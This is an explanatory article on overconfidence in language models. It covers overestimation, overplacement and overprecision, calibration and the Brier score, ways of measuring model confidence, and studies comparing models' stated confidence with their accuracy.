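# Overconfidence in language models' judgments of themselves and their rivals

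## What it means for a language model to be overconfident

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write replies. It can also estimate the chance that its answer is right or that it will beat an opponent, and it is overconfident when such estimates exceed its actual success rate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini debate each other and told each copy that its opponent was equally competent. On average, the copies estimated their own chances of winning at 70% after the opening speeches and 79% after the closing ones, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%.

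Words such as "expect" and "believe", when applied to a model, are shorthand for a figure it writes on request and do not imply inner conviction. The figures in the debate were too high, since two copies of one model cannot both be favourites, but they do not show what kind of mistake the model made. A copy that gives itself 70% may overrate its own speeches, underrate its opponent's, or have found some small advantage and attached far too much certainty to it.

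### Three forms of overconfidence

Earlier research on people had the same ambiguity. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 article in *Psychological Review*, Moore and Healy found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different errors. By their count, roughly 64% of the empirical studies dealt with people's estimates of their own performance or chances, 31% with how certain people are of their beliefs, and only 5% with how people rank themselves against others. Researchers had routinely assumed that all three errors had the same psychological cause.

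Overestimation means expecting a better result for oneself than one then achieves:

overestimation = expected own score − actual own score

Overplacement means believing one's advantage over others to be larger than it is. Someone who thinks herself better than a rival makes no error if she is better, so the formula takes the real gap away from the believed one:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected rival score) − (actual own score − actual rival score)

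Negative values are underestimation and underplacement.

A model can overestimate its own score and still underplace itself relative to a rival. For example, a model might expect to get 80 out of 100 questions right and expect a rival to get 85, when both get 60. The model has overestimated itself by 80 − 60 = 20 points. Its overplacement is (80 − 85) − (60 − 60) = −5, so it has underplaced itself by 5 points.

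Reordering the second formula shows how this can happen. Overplacement equals the model's overestimation of itself minus its overestimation of the rival, in this case 20 − 25. A model can overestimate its advantage by rating itself too high or by rating the rival too low, and one cannot tell which from the overplacement figure alone. An overplacement of 10 points could come from a model that overrates itself by 10 and judges the rival correctly, or from one that judges itself correctly and underrates the rival by 10.

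Overprecision means being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants. It concerns how wide a range of values the model considers likely, whereas overestimation and overplacement concern where that range is centred. Suppose the same model gives a 90% chance that its score will fall between 75 and 85. If it gives such ranges for many tests and its scores fall inside them only half the time, the ranges are too narrow.

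A win probability, a model's estimate of its chance of beating a given opponent, depends on all of these quantities. The model in the example expects to finish 5 points behind. If it treats the gap between the two scores as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 20 points, it should give itself a chance of about 40%. If the standard deviation is only 2.5 points, it should give itself about 2%. The correct figure for two equally good models is 50%, so both answers are too low, even though the model overrates its own score by a third.

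### Hard tasks and easy tasks

To study how the forms of overconfidence relate in people, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six subjects. Before each quiz, and again after it but before seeing the answers, the students assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The experimenters paid them for accurate forecasts as well as for good quiz results.

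The table shows average beliefs just after each quiz, as a number of questions out of ten. The column for the other person is the difference between the two columns beside it.

| Quiz | Actual score | Score students believed they had | Overestimation of self | Overplacement | Overestimation of the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 | −0.70 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
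| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 | +2.15 |

On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores but placed themselves too low relative to other people. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Across the 18 quizzes, the two measures of overconfidence had a correlation of −0.64. Within a single quiz, the correlation was weakly positive, averaging 0.29, simply because both measures rise when a student guesses a high score for himself. The errors showed no steady decline with practice, even though the students got full feedback after every round.

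Other studies in the same review had similar results. In one, contestants facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. Smokers overestimate their risk of lung cancer but think it is lower than that of other smokers.

Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, and where information is poor, a sensible guess stays close to what one expected beforehand. A person's estimate after a quiz is then a weighted average:

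estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression from taking the quiz

The weight w is larger for other people because taking a quiz reveals less about their scores than about one's own. Suppose a student expected scores of 5 out of 10, but the quiz is very hard and everyone gets 1. With illustrative weights of 0.2 for herself and 0.6 for a stranger, and an accurate impression of the scores, she estimates her own score at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and the stranger's at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. She overestimates herself by 0.8 and underplaces herself by 1.6. If everyone gets 9 instead, the same weights give 8.2 for her and 6.6 for the stranger, so she underestimates herself by 0.8 and overplaces herself by 1.6.

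The students' forecasts fit this account quite well. Between the first and second forecasts, they moved their estimates by 3.43 points for themselves and only 2.63 for the other person. Their final guesses about the other person also relied more on prior expectations than their guesses about themselves did.

Moore and Healy grant that their theory cannot explain wishful thinking or differences between individuals, and that it does little to predict when overprecision should occur. Their data showed overprecision at every level of difficulty. Students were 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The ranges contained the true score in 55.1% of forecasts made before a quiz and 85.6% of those made just after it.

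The human pattern may not carry over to language models, because the explanation for it assumes better information about oneself than about others, and a model may lack that advantage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' confidence in their own answers was too high on difficult questions and too low on the easiest. The study did not ask the models about rivals, so its result applies only to the half of the human pattern that concerns estimation.

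### Why evidence of one form is not evidence of another

A model that attaches 90% confidence to answers of which 70% are correct overestimates its accuracy, but this doesn't show how it would rank itself against a competitor. If models resembled people, they would overestimate themselves most on difficult questions and yet expect to lose to a competitor on those same questions. A claim that models overrate their chances in contests therefore needs evidence from contests, or at least separate estimates for the model and its competitor.

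The question "how sure are you that this answer is right?" mixes overprecision with overestimation, since anyone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates the chance of having got it right. Moore and Healy criticized most studies of overestimation in humans for this, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own measure. Asking how many of a set of questions were answered correctly, and how certain the respondent is of that number, separates the two. For example, a student who is quite certain that she failed an exam she passed shows overprecision combined with underestimation.

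Authors also use the terms differently. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate their scores as themselves, and then again in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Their overplacement score subtracts the error about oneself from the error about the other, which reverses Moore and Healy's order. The overplacement they report towards experts therefore means that the models overrated the expert by more than they overrated themselves, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. The "expert" was also the same model playing a role, with about the same accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence of how role-play affects confidence than of how a model judges a rival.

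### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability come true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a model can have either property without the other.

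Two hypothetical models each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Model B assigns 95% to each of its 60 right answers and 85% to each of its 40 wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, since discarding the answers below 90% removes every mistake and nothing else. However, its calibration is very poor, because all the answers it rated at 85% are wrong.

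Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A therefore scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Model B scores 1.

Michael and colleagues measure calibration with two figures. The first, which they call overconfidence, is average confidence minus accuracy. It comes to 0 for Model A and 91 − 60 = 31 points for Model B. They also compute the expected calibration error, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first figure. To do this, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For Model B the result is 0.6 × 5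 + 0.4 × 85 = 37 points. This is higher than 31 because Model B is slightly underconfident about its right answers, which offsets part of its overconfidence about its wrong answers in the first figure.

The eleven real models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of 9 points. They differed considerably in how closely their confidence followed their chances of success. One test asked the models to guess people's age at death, and Michael and colleagues used American life tables to calculate the probability that each guess would fall within the required number of years. Makers market five of the models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) as reasoning models, meaning that they can work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation between stated confidence and the calculated probability averaged 0.94 for these five and 0.48 for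 the other six. This correlation measures something close to discrimination, though it is not an AUROC.

The difference matters when someone tries to correct a model's confidence. A person with a record of Model B's past answers can learn to read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", which restores the calibration, but relabelling Model A's figures cannot add information they lack. Similarly, a model that gives itself a 70% chance against every opponent and wins 70% of its matches is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which matches it should enter.

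### Base models, post-training and reward models

Developers build a language model in stages, and some of these errors may arise at one stage and not at another. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks in many steps. Developers typically first train the model to imitate examples of good replies, then train it on feedback. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the assistant. Models also learn from answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests.

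Prasad and Nguyen, summarizing earlier research, report that the probabilities base models assign to words match their accuracy relatively well, but that calibration worsens after RLHF. Michael and colleagues suggest a possible reason: if people prefer confident-sounding replies, RLHF may teach a model to report more confidence than it should. Their suggestion concerns a model's certainty about its own answers. Underestimating opponents would be a separate error, and showing that training also causes it would require separate evidence.

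## How a model's view of its chances is measured

The estimates described so far are all numbers that a model wrote when asked. Researchers can also read a probability from the model's output layer, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or have the model place bets. These methods can give very different results for the same answers. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and it answered 67% correctly. When they asked for a confidence score out of 100, it gave at least 95 for 40% of its answers. The median probability its output layer assigned to its answer was above 99.5%. When they asked for fair betting odds, it offered even odds 55% of the time.

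### Stated probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for its chance of being correct. Some researchers request the answer and the probability in one reply, as *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) does. Others get the answer first, then show it to the model and ask how likely it is to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels at this second step, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similar scale and converts each label to the midpoint of its range, so "Almost certain" counts as 95%.

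Labels need fixed probability ranges because ordinary words are vague. Research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Numbers are also less precise than they look, because people tend to round them to multiples of five.

Models' confidence figures can be even coarser. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions. Partly for this reason, its AUROC averaged only 0.65 over twelve sets of questions. They tried 24 versions of the prompt and found very little difference. In Pawitan and Holmes's test on logical fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, but were right 62% and 66% of the time, respectively.

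Researchers with access to a model's output layer can measure its stated confidence more finely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) records the probability of each possible reply from "0%" to "100%", not just the one the model writes. For example, if a model would write "90%" with probability 0.6 and "80%" with probability 0.4, its average stated confidence is 86%.

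### The Brier score

To judge a stated probability, researchers need to compare it with what happened. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster states q for an event whose true probability is p, the expected score is:

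expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A model with a 70% chance of winning a match has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The gap between forecast and outcome must be squared because using the plain gap as the penalty would reward exaggeration. The same model's expected penalty would then be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

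The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Model A in the previous section, which gave 60% to every answer and got 60% of them right, scores 0.24. Model B, which gave 95% to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones, scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.85² = 0.29. This is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If Model B's 95% were replaced with 100% and its 85% with 0%, it would get a perfect score of 0.

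The argument for honesty assumes that the forecaster is trying to get a good score. A researcher can compute Brier scores for any set of forecasts, but scoring them afterward gives the model no incentive to state them honestly.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher simply reads the probability of the letter that the model chose. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product shrinks with every token and makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often average over the tokens instead. Another option is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare two possible replies:

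confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the result is 75%.

In older models, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. Shrivastava and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.74 from the answer probabilities of Llama 2 70B and 0.55 from its stated confidence. For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the figures were 0.72 and 0.50. Token probabilities could still be far too high. In the tests by Pawitan and Holmes, answers with higher token probabilities were more often right, but accuracy was well below the token probability except where that probability exceeded 99.999%.

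Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so a low probability for either wording doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about the city.

### Why written reasoning fixes the final probability

A more serious problem arises with models that reason in writing before they answer. Each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the gap is 3 inches", the model will almost certainly answer "3", whether or not that is correct.

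Writing r for one possible line of reasoning, the model's overall probability of giving an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(answer given question) = sum over r of P(r given question) × P(answer given question and r)

Suppose a model's reasoning has a 60% chance of concluding "2" and a 40% chance of concluding "3", and the model then has a 99% chance of writing the conclusion it reached. It will answer "2" about 60% of the time. But a researcher who reads the probability of the final token in a single reply will see 99%, whichever answer it gives. This is because the model's uncertainty is about which line of reasoning it will write, and that is settled by the time it answers.

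In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. The table gives accuracy and prediction rejection ratios on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. The prediction rejection ratio measures discrimination, and is 0 for a random ordering of the answers and 1 for a perfect one.

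| Measure | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

As the models got better at the problems, their answer probabilities became less useful, and in the version trained to reason they were almost useless. Reasoning raised these probabilities by similar amounts for right and wrong answers.

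To test the cause, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning of 3,900 replies to general-knowledge questions about pictures, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for answers without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, hiding the answer also helped, but hiding random tokens did considerable harm, perhaps because it destroyed steps of the calculation.

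*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found similar evidence in models that handle only text. The probability a model assigned to its final answer was usually near either its level without reasoning or its final level, and in most cases a single sentence moved it from one to the other. Google's gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The remaining reasoning had little influence on the answer.

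Some researchers therefore look for uncertainty in the reasoning itself. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that average token confidence across the reasoning is higher when the answer is right, though a few very confident passages can keep the average high even when many others are doubtful. One remedy is to average over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and take the lowest value. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this lowest-window score on 500 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. The score mostly measured the length of the reasoning, and once she controlled for length, it contained no information about correctness. She tested only one small model, so larger models may differ.

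### Why companies withhold token probabilities

Anyone can read token probabilities from a model whose files are public. For commercial models, researchers can get them only if the company's interface returns them, and often it does not. Shrivastava and colleagues could not get probabilities from GPT-4 or Claude-v1.3 in 2023. In the Google forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reported an error message that gemini-2.0-flash did not support them.

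One likely reason is security. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that outsiders could reconstruct the last layer of some commercial models from the probabilities their interfaces exposed. OpenAI and Google then added defences. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model computes in from only 20 such values.

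Getting token probabilities from a reasoning model can require switching its reasoning off. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from GPT-5.1 after setting its reasoning effort to "none". This setting is the default for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, but was not available for earlier reasoning models such as o3. A researcher who uses this setting measures the model's confidence in answers it gives without reasoning, which may be quite different from the answers its users get.

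Without access to GPT-4's probabilities, Shrivastava and colleagues used Llama 2's probabilities as confidence scores for GPT-4's answers. These scores predicted GPT-4's mistakes slightly better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did. They are useful for catching errors, but they reflect which questions are hard for Llama 2 and don't measure how GPT-4 rates itself.

### Repeated sampling

Sampling measures confidence without access to the output layer. The researcher asks the same question several times, with the model set to vary its replies, and counts how many replies match the most common answer. If seven out of ten match, the confidence is 70%. Because the model reasons afresh on each attempt, sampling captures the uncertainty that the final token probability misses. This explains why agreement improved with reasoning in the table above while answer probabilities got worse.

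Sampling a model ten times takes ten times as much computation as sampling it once, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If a model gives a certain answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten attempts has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. For open questions, someone must also decide which differently worded answers count as the same.

Agreement shows how consistently a model answers, not how likely it is to be right. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. In a test by Welch and colleagues on identifying cat and dog breeds, agreement's rejection ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when they prompted the model to reason, although they describe agreement as reliable when models reason.

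Another method, similar to sampling but requiring less computation, is to ask the model to reconsider and see whether it keeps its answer. The result depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Mistral Large 2 kept only 13% of its answers on the cause-and-effect questions when Pawitan and Holmes wrote "Please think again carefully", but 98% when they first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a double-check.

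### What a bet reveals

People sometimes test a claim of confidence by asking the speaker to bet on it. Suppose a bettor puts its chance of being right at p and can stake any amount s at even odds, winning s if it is right and losing s if it is wrong:

expected gain = ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

When p is above 50%, the expected gain grows with the stake. A bettor that maximises expected money therefore stakes everything it has, whether p is 51% or 99%, so its stake shows only that p is above 50%.

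This is a reckless way to bet. At p = 0.75, the chance of surviving ten such bets in a row is about 6%. A more cautious bettor might maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. If it stakes a fraction f of its bankroll, it maximises:

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The derivative, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero at f = 2p − 1, which gamblers call the Kelly stake. It is 20% of the bankroll at p = 0.6, 50% at p = 0.75 and 80% at p = 0.9. An observer can infer the bettor's probability from the stake, using p = (1 + f)/2, but only by assuming that the bettor follows this rule. If a bettor always stakes half the Kelly amount, they would bet 25% at p = 0.75, and the observer would wrongly infer a probability of 62.5%.

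Another approach is to have the model set betting odds. Pawitan and Holmes asked each model for fair odds on its answer and warned it that a person could take either side of a one-dollar bet. A model that is 75% sure should offer 3:1. If it offers 1:1 instead, the person can bet that the answer is right and expect to gain 50 cents from the model.

The models' odds made little sense. GPT-4o offered 1:1 odds for 55% of its answers on one of Pawitan and Holmes's prompts, and for 81% on a shorter prompt that asked only for fair odds. Taken literally, 1:1 odds mean that GPT-4o thought its answer was as likely to be wrong as right. Yet when they asked it to reconsider, it kept 96% of the answers for which it had offered those odds. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood betting odds, perhaps because they had asked for brief replies.

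The other models' odds were hard to interpret because the models may have reversed them. GPT-4-turbo offered 1:1 for 22% of its answers and lower odds for all the rest. An offer of 1:4 could mean a 20% chance of being right, or an 80% chance if reversed. Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1, which is reasonable for yes-or-no questions because a model that thought its answer was probably wrong should have given the other one. Even so, the odds from GPT-4-turbo and Mistral had no significant association with accuracy.

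It is also unclear how fictional money could act as an incentive for a model. Moore and Healy paid their students for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot spend its winnings, and its balance exists only as text in the conversation. Telling a model to maximise the balance may still affect what it writes, because developers train models to follow instructions and the training text includes much writing about gambling. However, the instruction does not specify how much risk the model should take, and researchers cannot convert a stake into a probability without knowing that.

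### Todasco's prediction market

The main experiment with stakes is a pilot reported in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), in which models bet on whether other models would answer correctly, rather than on their own answers. Todasco had GPT-5 generate 100 questions in mathematics and logic and gave them to six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90%, DeepSeek R1 97% and a model listed as DeepSeek R2 95%, while Claude 3 Haiku answered only 38% correctly and Gemma 2 2B 22%.

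Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then forecast whether each answer would be right. They saw the questions and a short description of each of the six models, but not the models' names. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the forecasters learned which answers were correct.

In the control runs, the forecasters only predicted "yes" or "no". In the wager runs, they began with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. The total staked in a round could not exceed the current bankroll, and the forecasters were prompted to maximise their balance. Each forecaster did three runs of each kind, for a total of 5,400 predictions with wagers and 5,400 without.

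Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with wagers and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds with wagers and by 2.9 points without, a significant difference (p = .011). Part of the larger gain came from a lower starting point, since first-round accuracy was 75.3% with wagers and 79.4% without.

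Todasco considers the stakes themselves the more important result, because larger bets were more often right:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes could reveal this information only because the forecasters did not maximise expected money. To do that in the first round, a forecaster would have staked 100,000 coins on each of its ten or so safest predictions and one coin on each of the others. Instead, about four-fifths of all bets were between 1,001 and 40,000 coins. The forecasters did not follow a simple Kelly rule either. Under that rule, a very small stake would imply a probability near 50%, but bets with very small stakes were right 74% of the time. In one run, Qwen staked one coin on every prediction in the first round,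 and 70% of those predictions were correct.

The table probably overstates how well stakes measured confidence. It combines all four rounds, and both bankrolls and accuracy grew over the runs. In the first round, a million coins had to cover 150 bets, so the average stake could not exceed about 6,700. By the start of the fourth round, the average bankroll was 4.3 million, which allowed an average stake of up to about 29,000. Large bets may therefore have been right more often partly because the forecasters placed more of them later, when they had more coins and knew the six models better.

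The task was also fairly easy once a forecaster had worked out which models were weak. Always predicting "yes" for the four strong models and "no" for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the forecasters were on average in either condition. They could not have known this rule at the outset, but they could have learned it from the feedback. With wagers, the forecasters predicted success for Gemma 29% of the time, compared with 48% in the control runs, which was closer to its true success rate of 22%.

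Todasco argues that betting provides a confidence signal without requiring probabilities. But the control runs did not ask for probabilities either, so the pilot cannot show that stakes work better than asking for them. He also acknowledges that he did very little to convince the forecasters that LLMCoin mattered, and suggests that future studies ask for explicit probabilities and use the Brier score.

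### Choosing a method

A stated probability is the natural measure of how a model rates its chance of winning a contest or finishing a task, because it can be about any event and researchers can score it against the outcome. Sampling the model's answers repeatedly is a poor substitute, because a model that internally rates its chances at 70% may well answer "yes" every time it is asked whether it will win, which would be recorded as 100%. The "bets" in the debates run by Prasad and Nguyen were also stated probabilities, since the debaters wrote numbers from 0 to 100 with nothing at stake.

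Stated probabilities are the easiest way to tell whether a model overestimates itself or underestimates a rival, because researchers can ask it about each competitor separately. The probability of the model generating its answer, or how often it repeats that answer across ten attempts, does not show how it rates a rival's ability.

Token probabilities take little compute to obtain and are often effective for finding which answers are likely to be wrong when a model answers directly. For models that reason first, agreement between sampled answers is usually a better guide. Bets are most useful for studying whether a model risks more when it is more confident. Researchers who use bets should also ask for a probability, so that they can tell whether an unusual bet reflects an unusual belief or an unusual attitude to risk.

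## How far models overrate the answers they give

The simplest way to test a model's confidence is to ask it questions with known answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions and asked them how likely each of their answers was to be right. To get questions the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they used a program that applied rules of logic to facts from the database Wikidata. For example, the program could take the fact that Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature and derive that the claim that he won it is false.

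They also put 2,000 of the questions to online participants, each of whom answered ten.

| Respondent | Correct | Average stated confidence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

All five models were overconfident, and four of them stated almost the same confidence even though their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time but stated 94% confidence. People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but much less confident, and they gave nearly 35% of their answers a 50:50 chance of being right.

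Within each model, higher confidence did go with higher accuracy. Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship, which for GPT-4o was:

accuracy = 0.80 − 2.57 × (1 − stated confidence)

When GPT-4o stated 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time. At 90%, the line relating its confidence to its accuracy gives an accuracy of only 54%, so the gap grows from about 20 points to 36 as stated confidence falls. People who said they were certain were right 81% of the time, but their gap shrank as they became less sure. When they said 50%, they were right 54% of the time.

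Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of those who know least about a subject to overrate themselves most. A simpler reading is that GPT-4o used only the top of the scale, so a drop from 100% to 90% meant what a much larger drop would have meant if it had used the whole scale. Rescaling its figures could correct for that but would not make them very informative, because GPT-4o's confidence explained only 7% of the variation in whether its answers were right.

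Models also use only the top of the scale on professional exams. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, median confidence on 2,487 exam questions ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and scores varied little around the median. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o answered 70% of the questions correctly but gave 98% of its answers a confidence score of 8 or higher, including 67 of the 71 wrong ones.

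Using these models can make people more overconfident too. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues let participants revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Participants' accuracy rose by roughly 6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, the increase in overconfidence was 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

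### Forecasts before a task and estimates after it

Researchers can also ask a model how many questions it expects to get right in total, which measures overestimation more directly than asking for a probability for each answer. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues did this in five studies comparing chatbots with people (*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, *Memory & Cognition*, 2025).

Two of the studies were about future events. Each week for ten weeks of the 2023 American football season, about 50 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winner of every game and then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT estimated 67.1% and got 66.4% right, so it was well calibrated. Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%, a difference just short of statistical significance. People were slightly underconfident, estimating 58.7% and getting 60.6%.

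ChatGPT's result is less impressive than it looks. Its estimates barely changed from week to week, while its actual accuracy varied considerably. Its confidence in individual games had an AUROC of 0.55, not clearly better than chance.

People and language models predicted the winners of nine categories at the 2024 Academy Awards and estimated their own scores. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra got an average of 6.13 right over 15 runs, and its average estimate was also 6.13. Its estimate was off by 0.8 of a category in a typical run, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 5.83 and got 5.20, which was not a significant difference, while people estimated 4.29 and got 3.65. All the runs covered the same ceremony, so a single surprise winner could have changed the score of every run that made the same prediction.

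In the other three studies, respondents gave a forecast after a short practice round with feedback, and another estimate after the main task, which had no feedback. In one, they identified 20 quick sketches. Another had 22 trivia questions that asked whether a number was above or below a given value, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The last had 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up online. Each model did the sketch task 30 times and the other two 100 times each.

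| Task | Respondent | Actual score | Forecast before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
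| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

The models usually overestimated their scores, sometimes by a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, yet its estimate rose from 10 before the task to 14 afterwards. The Claude Sonnet models were the exception. Sonnet 3.5 had the best trivia score and underestimated it before and after the task, and Sonnet 3.7's forecast for the university questions was slightly too low.

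Bittel wrote in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article, that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations after a task. This fits the drawing game but is too strong as a general claim, because both Claude models made more accurate estimates after the trivia questions than before them, and Haiku 3.5 did so again on the university questions. People's estimates did not improve on the trivia questions. They had forecast their average score almost exactly but afterwards put it below what guessing would achieve.

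### How difficulty changes the sign

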